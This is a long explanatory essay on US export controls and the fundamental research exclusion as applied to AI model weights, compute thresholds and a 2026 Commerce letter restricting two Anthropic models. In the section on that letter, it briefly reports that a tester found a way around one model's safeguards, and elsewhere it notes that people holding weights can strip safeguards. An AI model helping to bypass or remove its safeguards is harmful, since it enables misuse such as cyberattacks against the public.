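# Should AI Safety Research and Model Weights Count as Exempt Fundamental Research?

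## What export controls cover and what they leave to open research

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can go to another country or to a foreign national. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from rivals. In the United States, sharing controlled technical information in an email, a lab tour or a conversation can count as an export. American law makes a large exception, called the fundamental research exclusion, for science that researchers intend to publish. Universities have long relied on it to take on foreign students and work with foreign colleagues without first getting a licence.

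Nobody designed the exclusion with AI in mind, and it is unclear how much AI research it covers. Much of the leading work happens inside companies, which publish some results and keep others private. The debate is mostly about model weights, interpretability (research into what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does), and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or building a weapon.

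Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which starts from roughly random values and adjusts them gradually until the model's outputs fit the data. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights, stored in a set of files. Anyone with those files, the comparatively short program that runs them and enough computing power can operate the model without the developer's help or knowledge, and can train it further for their own purposes. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, even when producing them was very expensive. Some developers let anyone download the weights (open-weight models), while others keep them private and sell access to the running model (closed-weight models).

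### Two sets of rules

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, along with related technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses and, in principle, much more. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion or another agency's exclusive control removes it. So is every item of US origin anywhere in the world, and so are many foreign products that contain US parts or depend on US know-how.

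Whether an item subject to the EAR needs an export licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and shows which exports need a licence. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, which includes ordinary pencils and a lot of unlisted know-how. Exporters can usually send EAR99 items without a licence unless the country, recipient or use is restricted.

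The list covers goods, software and "technology", which has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines technology as information needed for the "development," "production" or "use" of an item, or to install, maintain, repair or refurbish it. The information can take any form, including drawings, formulae, manuals and spoken words. Information that isn't needed for any of those purposes is not technology and, with one minor exception, is outside the EAR whether or not it is published.

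Many entries narrow the control further, to technology "required" for a listed item, meaning only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C let a manufacturer reach only 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 or more. Although the manufacturer needs all five methods to make the controlled product, only D and E count as "required" technology.

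Model weights fit awkwardly under the definitions of software and technology, neither of which mentions them. Software is a collection of programs, which are sequences of instructions for a computer to carry out, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads. Weights seem closer to technology, which is information needed for some item, because nobody can use the model without them, but they are arguably most of the item itself.

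### Exports that happen inside the country

*Export*, the section in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the term, includes sending something out of the United States and giving technology or source code to a foreign person already in the country. Laboratories worry more about the second case, which BIS calls a deemed export and treats as an export to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who has since become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs and people cannot readily read, but sending object code abroad is still an export.

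The deemed-export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected statuses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. The guidance lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical users of deemed-export licences.

A deemed export takes place through a "release". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when someone passes on that technology or code to them in speech or writing. A visitor who walks past a sealed machine and learns nothing about how it works has not received a release. Using a password or decryption key to give someone access to technology needs the same authorisation as exporting it to that person would. At an AI company with foreign staff, sharing a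 code repository or writing on a whiteboard could therefore involve a release. If the material needs a licence for a colleague's country, and no exclusion or exception applies, the company must have that licence before the colleague sees it.

### The 1985 directive

The policy behind the research exclusion comes from the Reagan White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive followed a National Academy of Sciences study which found that open university science had played only a minor part in the loss of technology to the Soviet Union.

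The directive defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, where owners or governments ordinarily restrict the results. Its policy is that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control over federally funded work, the government uses classification. An agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant, and review its grants periodically after that. If it does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

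This promise is narrower than is often assumed. It covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't directly protect a company that pays for its own AI research. It is also presidential policy, which a later president can replace, and its last clause allows restrictions under statutes, including those that authorise export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early response in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described relief among academics but found a loophole in the directive and in the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers.

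Later administrations have nonetheless kept the directive. Ashton Carter, then an Under Secretary of Defense, told the Pentagon in a memo not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless they were classified, the Federation of American Scientists reported. His wording was nearly the same as that of a 2008 Pentagon memo. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown, treats the directive as still current but under pressure from research security rules aimed mostly at China. The National Science Foundation has restricted awards to people and institutions tied to certain foreign talent programmes. A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2025 would deny universities federal money for fundamental research with a broad class of Chinese institutions.

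Those measures work through grant conditions and do not change the wording of the export exclusion. They could still reduce how much research qualifies for it, because researchers who accept a security restriction to get a grant may lose the exclusion.

### Information that is already public

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put the policy into two rules, whose present wording dates from its 2016 rulemaking. Section 734.7 covers information that is already public, and section 734.8 covers research results intended for publication. The text in the 2024 print of the regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) was still in force in August 2026, apart from a longer list of firearm entries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) amended the same part of the regulations in November 2026, but the announced changes concern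 chips and data centres.

Under clause (a) of section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so not subject to the EAR, once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, conferences that the interested public can attend, and public websites. The clause also lets an author send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers, organisers of open conferences or researchers engaged in fundamental research, at home or abroad, provided the author intends it to become public if it is accepted. Without that provision, an author could need a licence to send a controlled paper to a foreign reviewer.

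Clauses (b) and (c) keep some encryption software and some computer files for making firearms subject to the EAR even after anyone can download them.

Section 734.7 does not depend on who did the work, why, or whether it was research. A company can bring commercial software within it by posting the software for everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also read the rules as leaving the act of posting uncontrolled. In questions and answers that were part of the regulations in 2011, it wrote that the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction in question itself makes public. Those answers predate the 2016 wording and are no longer in the regulations, so they are only evidence of how BIS has understood the rules. They remain useful because they deal with concrete cases.

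### Results on their way to publication

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software from the EAR if they arise during or result from fundamental research and are "intended to be published". Clause (c) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics that meets two conditions. Its results "ordinarily are published" and circulate widely among other researchers, and the people doing the work have not agreed to any limits meant to protect proprietary interests or national security.

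The wording follows NSDD-189 closely but differs in ways that matter for AI. It doesn't require research to be federally funded or done at a university. BIS said in 2011 that the type of institution does not matter in principle, since people also do fundamental research in industry and federal laboratories, and that the intent and freedom to publish identify it. BIS also left out the directive's explicit contrast between fundamental research and industrial development and design. A corporate laboratory can therefore use the exclusion if it intends to publish and its researchers are free to do so.

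In the definition, "ordinarily" refers to the kind of research, while in the rule, "intended to be published" refers to the particular result. If a company works in a field where everyone publishes but decides not to publish one finding, that finding does not qualify for the exemption.

Clause (b) explains when somebody else's right to read a paper first destroys the intention to publish. The basic condition is that the researchers are free to publish without restriction. Three sorts of prepublication review are compatible with that:

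- a review solely to protect patent rights, if it causes only a temporary delay;
- a sponsor's review solely to check that the authors are not inadvertently giving away proprietary information which the sponsor supplied;
- a review of work by scientists at a federal agency or a federally funded research centre, under a suitable system that the agency or centre has set up for the purpose.

Most disputes are likely to be about the sponsor's review, because it can go beyond its permitted purpose. A sponsor may check that its own secrets stay out of the paper. But if it uses the review to consider whether the new results are worth keeping as trade secrets, the research stops being fundamental, according to the 2011 answers from BIS. This applies even if the sponsor could keep the results secret only with the researcher's voluntary cooperation.

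Three notes to clause (b) cover government review and restrictions that have ended. Results subject to publication restrictions qualify as fundamental research once every restriction has expired or been lifted. Research submitted voluntarily to US government review counts as intended for publication when its release complies with that review and any resulting controls. If the government funds the work and imposes specific security controls, the results qualify only after the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. Specific controls include a government right to refuse publication, limits on showing drafts to non-citizens, and limits on which nationalities may join the project. A contract's reminder that export law exists is not a specific control, nor is a reminder that the government can classify information.

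Two notes to clause (a) limit the exclusion, and both affect AI laboratories. Under one of them, technology that is already subject to the EAR stays subject to it even if somebody releases it in order to do fundamental research. The University of Hawaii tells its staff that "output data" may be open to foreign nationals while "input data" from a sponsor may still be restricted. Suppose a professor needs a chip maker's confidential process to run an experiment, and sharing that process with a foreign student requires a licence for the student's country. The professor cannot share it without a licence just because the eventual paper will be open. The exclusion also covers only technology and software, and Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, warns its researchers that it does not extend to all of the lab's activities. A prototype that comes out of open research is a commodity, so sending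 it abroad is an ordinary export.

Under the other note, technology or software from research results becomes subject to the EAR once researchers, institutions or companies decide to keep it restricted or proprietary, provided it is otherwise within the scope of the regulations. That scope covers almost everything in the United States. The rule seems to apply to each item separately, because the note refers to technology or software "contained in research results" and clause (b) applies "to the extent" that the researchers are free to publish it. So if a laboratory publishes a paper but withholds the code, on the most natural reading the code is subject to the EAR even though the paper is not.

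### An exclusion is not a licence exception

The EAR contain many licence exceptions, which let exporters who meet certain conditions send controlled items without applying for a licence. The items remain subject to the EAR. The exporter has to show that the exception applies, and BIS can narrow it for particular countries or recipients.

Technology that falls under the fundamental research exclusion is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) at all. This matters for collaborations with organisations on the Entity List, where the Bureau of Industry and Security names foreign organisations subject to special licensing requirements. According to the Bureau, those requirements cannot apply to a collaboration that stays within fundamental research. If the project comes to involve an item that is subject to the EAR, a licence may be necessary.

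Research that falls outside the EAR can still violate Treasury sanctions, which are separate law. The EAR also control certain activities of US persons, wherever they are, connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or foreign military intelligence. An American who helps a foreign weapons programme may therefore violate the EAR even if all the research involved is public.

The exclusion is also a choice by the regulator. BIS states at the start of Part 734 that the part describes how far BIS has used the government's legal authority over exports, not the full extent of that authority. Whether BIS could amend the rules to control published weights or open safety research therefore depends on the statutes and the Constitution, not on the current text.

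### Narrower versions in the ITAR, Wassenaar and EU rules

The ITAR also have a research exclusion, but it is narrower. Information in the public domain is not subject to ITAR controls, according to Casemine's copy of the regulations, and fundamental research is one route into the public domain. The current text of 22 CFR 120.34, which CustomsMobile reproduces as of February 2026, limits that route to research at "accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S.," which leaves out private AI laboratories. Stony Brook University's comparison of the two definitions shows that university research also does not qualify under the ITAR if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply to the results.

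Unpublished results are also less secure under the ITAR. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* cautions that they may not count as public domain until the responsible US agency approves them for unlimited release. The ITAR definition of technical data, as quoted in Berkeley Lab's *technical data technology*, excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. A company researcher whose finding relates directly to a weapon has to rely on that exclusion or on some other route to the public domain.

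Most other Western countries follow a different model. Some forty states coordinate their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and EU Regulation 2021/821 makes those lists law in all member states. The Arrangement and the Regulation both exempt technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research". BIS defines the same term in the EAR as theoretical or experimental work whose main purpose is to gain new knowledge of basic principles or observable facts, and which is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

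The European exemption depends on the purpose of the research, while the American exclusion depends mainly on openness, so a project can qualify for one and not the other. A company that studies neural networks purely to understand how they learn, and keeps the results secret, could qualify in Europe but not in the United States. An applied project with a firm plan to publish qualifies for the American exclusion from the start, but in Europe its results, if they are of a listed kind, stay controlled until publication puts them in the public domain. The European exemption also appears only in the note on technology, not in the matching note on software, so it would be of little use for weights if a regulator classified them as software.

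### The same finding in three places

Suppose a Chinese citizen studying for a doctorate in the United States on a student visa discovers a way of laying out circuits that raises a chip's performance past a controlled level. Suppose also that the method is unpublished, that it is "required" technology for an entry on the Commerce Control List, and that exporting it to China needs a licence.

If the student works at a university on an ordinary grant with no limits on publication, the finding is outside the EAR as soon as it exists. BIS said in 2011 that a professor did not need a licence for a foreign graduate student to work in the laboratory, as long as the research was fundamental. The student may see the data as they come in and discuss them with an expert in China before the paper is published. BIS advised professors that they should probably assume a visiting Chinese scientist would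 face questions later about anything of military value, and it put worried professors in touch with government scientists.

The same student might instead work on a project funded by a chip company, under a contract that lets the company withhold any result it wants to keep as a trade secret. That work does not count as fundamental research, because the researchers have accepted a proprietary restriction. As the rule is worded, this is true even if the company never withholds anything. The university needs a licence before the student's American colleagues share the controlled details with the student. If the company later clears everything for publication without restriction or delay, the findings are no longer subject to the EAR from that point, even before they appear in print.

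A government veto is harder to analyse. BIS considered a Defense Department contract that gave the department ninety days to review papers and the right to approve any foreign national on the project. In 2011 it said that sharing results still fell under the exclusion as long as it complied with those conditions. That would let a foreign student work on the project once the department approved. The current note also requires that the researchers be free to publish, so an approved student might still have to wait for the paper to clear review.

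Finally, suppose the student has graduated and makes the discovery as an employee of the chip company, which keeps it secret. The finding is subject to the EAR. Colleagues must be as careful about discussing it with the new employee as they would be about emailing it to Beijing, and the company must apply for a deemed-export licence. Publishing the finding would end these restrictions but would also give it to the company's competitors.

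All of this assumes that the finding is on the control list. If it were not, and so were classed as EAR99, the student could normally work on it in all three places without a licence, but the secret and open versions would still differ in legal status. BIS could require a licence for the secret version at any time, by adding an entry to the list or by sending the company an is-informed letter, which tells that company alone that it now needs a licence for a named item. BIS would have to change the exclusion itself before it could do the same for the open version.

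## How export controls have been applied to AI models so far

The US government has tried both of these methods on AI models, though neither restriction applies today. BIS added an entry for model weights to the Commerce Control List in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but lifted the letter's licence requirement after eighteen days.

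### The 2025 entry for model weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips. The new entry covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. An exporter would need a licence to send those weights to any other country.

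For this one entry, BIS classified the weights as technology rather than software, giving them an ECCN with the letter E (technology) instead of D (software). However, the rule's preamble also described AI models as "software programs".

BIS justified the control first by arguing that weights are hard to replace. Developers often publish a model's architecture, and competitors can sometimes reverse engineer it, but without trained weights the model's output is meaningless. Producing new weights for a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, and BIS was already restricting those chips. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with tasks such as making a chemical weapon. And because the files are easy to copy, BIS thought that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group the model's full capabilities.

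BIS would have presumed that licence applications should be denied for most destinations and approved for eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Under an exception, companies headquartered in the United States or one of those eighteen places could also receive weights without a licence if they had specified security measures in place. The exception covered their facilities anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

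The rule also covered models trained abroad. If a foreign company trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the model's weights would be subject to the EAR too. BIS reasoned that stolen weights were equally dangerous wherever the model was trained.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted deemed exports to foreign employees of organisations headquartered in the United States or the eighteen listed places. A Chinese engineer at an American AI company could therefore have worked directly with the most advanced weights without a licence. The exemption depended on employment, so it apparently would not have covered a visiting researcher from a Chinese university.

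### What the rule left free

Entry 4E091 did not control open weights. Its first note applied the exclusion for published material in section 734.7(a), so the entry stopped covering a model's parameters once anyone could download them. BIS said this was consistent with its general practice, but it also gave policy reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It found that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". The benefits it listed included the work of small independent groups that study model safety and defences against AI-enabled attacks, and the chance for outside researchers and governments to assess the models' risks.

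Those two explanations have different implications for future controls. If published weights are outside the EAR because of section 734.7, BIS would have to amend its regulations before it could require licenses for them. If BIS chose not to control them because the benefits outweighed the risks, it could change its mind when a more dangerous open model appeared, and it promised in the preamble to keep monitoring for that reason. BIS did not say whether it thought the existing exclusion would have prevented it from controlling published weights.

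The note also did not mention weights that a developer had finished training and firmly intended to release. Such weights are not yet published, so the developer would have had to rely on the fundamental research exclusion in section 734.8 until the release.

BIS made room for people who adapt open models. Further training of a published model did not bring the result under control unless it used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or more than 25 per cent of a second figure described below, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the fixed allowance as 2 × 10^25, but the text of the control list says 2.5 × 10^25, and the regulatory text would normally prevail.)

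That second figure was a floor that rose as open models improved. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be free of the control, even though it was above the original threshold. The allowance for adapting open models would also rise, to 7.5 × 10^25. Exporters could rely on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model. To give them certainty, BIS added that the floor should not fall when training methods became more efficient.

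The Bureau of Industry and Security based the floor on foreign availability, arguing that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. The definition of "published" doesn't depend on the publisher's nationality, so an open release by a Chinese company could have loosened the control on American closed models.

BIS justified the floor by comparing models' capabilities, but the legal text compared numbers of operations. A company with secret, more efficient training methods could build a model that was stronger than any published one but used fewer operations than the floor, and the entry would not have covered it. BIS knew that such methods existed, because elsewhere in the preamble it partly attributed closed models' lead to their developers' proprietary algorithms.

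Finally, the rule placed no new limits on using a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. BIS presented this as a main advantage of controlling weights, because the files would stay in secure places while people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models.

### Counting the operations

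BIS used training operations as a stand-in for capability, on the evidence that models of a given design improve as developers spend more computing power on them. A technical note to 4E091 showed exporters how to count. For each piece of training data, the model first makes a prediction. In a simple network this takes one multiplication and one addition for every weight, or two operations. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each weight and costs about twice as much, or four operations. The total is therefore about six operations per weight per piece of data:

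operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. For a language model, D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words into which the developer splits the text. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is just under the threshold. Two trillion more tokens would take it over, to 1.008 × 10^26. So could later training, because the count included fine-tuning as well as the initial training. This developer would have had only 4 × 10^24 operations left for everything it did to the model afterwards.

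An exporter could have learned little from the number of weights alone, because 4E091 counted the operations that training required, and many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Training a model that has a trillion weights but uses 100 billion of them for each token takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations on the same 40 trillion tokens. That is a quarter of the figure for the smaller model, which uses all its weights for every token.

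BIS also tried to stop developers from keeping the operation count low by training a model on the output of a larger one. When more than ten per cent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add to the count the operations spent on generating the data and, if that model's weights were private, the operations spent on training it. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and uses a fifth of them on text generated by its own private model, which took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Neither model reaches the threshold alone, but the new one would count as having used at least 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the company would need a licence to export it unless the rising floor or the licence exception applied.

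By the end of 2026 the threshold looked like a poor guide to which models were the most advanced. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, which makes it roughly comparable with the count in 4E091. Vladimir Nesov replied that because Kaplan said only "most", the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. It is therefore unclear from Kaplan's statement whether 4E091 would have covered the two models that Commerce restricted in June 2026.

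Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, concluded from the same figures that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

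His proposal is for regulating large AI developers in general, and it would be harder to defend as an export control. BIS had set the threshold at 10^26 because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. With a threshold of 10^25, a developer would need a licence for a model with 400 billion weights after only about 4.2 trillion tokens of training. This threshold would cover more efficient and capable models, but also many that a foreign buyer could get elsewhere.

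BIS said in 2025 that it would consider better measures of capability if they became available. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies use it to set common limits on their own progress. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems, whereas 4E091 counted the computing power used in that stage.

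### When the entry ceased to apply

The official record shows a much slower process of rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule than *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes. That Lawfare article says President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In one version of its press release, the department said it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one. Commerce later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had only begun the process of repeal and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), concluded that the rule "remains legally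 in effect" until Commerce completes the repeal. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule as part of its new regulation on chips and data centres, and said it had never enforced the old rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed effective 19 November.

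The entry was on the control list for 22 months, but no exporter ever had to comply with it. Closed weights no longer have their own entry. Unless another entry covers a particular model, its unpublished weights are presumably EAR99 and seldom need a licence.

### The letter to Anthropic

The entry was therefore still on the list in June 2026, when Commerce decided to restrict two named models, but Commerce did not use it. Instead, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic took this to mean it had to suspend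 all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. It could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

Unlike 4E091, the letter named two models and set no threshold for training operations. Commerce applied it to people using the models through an API, whom the Diffusion Rule had not covered. It also covered the foreign employees whom the rule had expressly exempted, and it took effect immediately, with no period for comment or compliance.

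Commerce acted after an American company reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rozenshtein recounts a disagreement over how serious the discovery was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow technique that exposed a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew of those flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If Anthropic was right about the other models, restricting two of its own would have done little to hinder foreign attackers, because they could have used a competitor's.

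Commerce had fairly regularly used is-informed letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the Anthropic letter unprecedented in breadth because it restricted every foreign national's access to products that had needed no licence the day before. The analysis also noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. That history makes the letter weaker evidence of how the government would treat AI developers in general.

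Commerce relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

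Mayer Brown saw problems with both treating the models as technology and relying on section 744.22. The government had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as technology, the models would have to be needed for some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But section 744.22 covers only particular countries, and Commerce had used it to require licences for Canadian and British users as well as Chinese and Russian ones.

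The fundamental research exclusion would not have helped Anthropic, because it keeps the weights of both models private. An open-weight developer would have been in a stronger position, because section 744.22(b) does not cover published weights. Commerce would have had to rely on the statute alone, or change its regulations first, to send that developer a similar letter.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The letter made no such exemptions for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

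### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The legal question that the letter raised is still open. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

The weights are the easiest to fit into the existing rules, but a control on them would not affect customers who use a model through an API, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. It would affect foreign employees who handle the files. Rozenshtein warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

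Commerce might instead have meant to control the model's outputs. If the control list covers technology for building a certain hacking tool, and a model explains to a foreign user how to build it, the answer is arguably controlled technology and giving it to the user is arguably an export. On this theory, most conversations with the model would need no licence. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only as a precaution, because the developer's filters could not be trusted to stop the answers that did need one. The factual dispute over Fable's safeguards therefore mattered to the legal case.

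The broadest possibility is that any use of the running model counts as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, where it treated remote use of a program as not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that companies had relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. The rule on releases seems to support them, since a chatbot user does not see the weights or learn their values. The Diffusion Rule is consistent with this view but is weaker evidence for it, because BIS said only that it was placing no new restrictions on APIs, not that it lacked the power to do so.

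The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 statute to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. That is a reasonable inference about what the House believed, but a bill that has passed one chamber is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and supporters can vote for a bill just to remove doubt. BIS's own opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency read its rules over several years.

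The chip regulation of November 2026 also addresses remote access, but it does so by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Because BIS licenses the supply of the hardware, the regulation doesn't depend on treating a customer's use of a distant computer as an export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in June 2026. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked the court to set the order aside and forbid its enforcement, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Once Commerce lifted the restrictions, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

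If BIS stands by the letter's reasoning, the effects could go far beyond Anthropic. Mayer Brown suggested that on a broad reading, any company could need licences to let foreign customers use an AI service, or to let foreign employees build and maintain one. On a narrower reading, Commerce was concerned only with the offensive abilities of these particular models. The firm thought BIS could clarify its position by publishing a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items without a permanent entry yet. Developers would then at least know which technical features the government considered dangerous.

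### Government review before release

On 2 June 2026, only ten days before Commerce sent its letter, a White House executive order set up a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government before deploying their most advanced models. It did not give the government a veto. On 26 June, the day of the partial relief for Mythos 5, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government in advance and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a short-term step toward general release, Mayer Brown reported.

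Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thought the letter offered no such protection because it set no standard that a developer could meet. He thought Congress would have to write one if the government wanted to license frontier models.

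An open-weight developer can go through voluntary review and keep the fundamental research exclusion, as long as it follows the outcome of the review and still intends to publish. If it instead agrees to give the model only to selected partners and drops its plan to publish, the weights become subject to the EAR, like those of any other closed model.

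## Four views on where the line should run

Most people who argue about open AI never mention the fundamental research exclusion. University associations defend it by name, but in comments about other technologies. Technology companies argue about open weights and say little about export law.

Suppose a company has trained a powerful model, written a paper on how it works inside, found a cheaper way to train the next one, and tested whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The four views still lead to different rules on which of these results the company should be free to publish and who should decide.

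### Exempt both the findings and the published weights

Companies that build or use open models have made the broadest case for leaving published weights unrestricted. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter of 24 July with more than two hundred signatories, including Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Mozilla, the open research group EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

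The signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". When the weights are open, many independent researchers can test a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. The signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they don't think this justifies a ban. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would push the work overseas.

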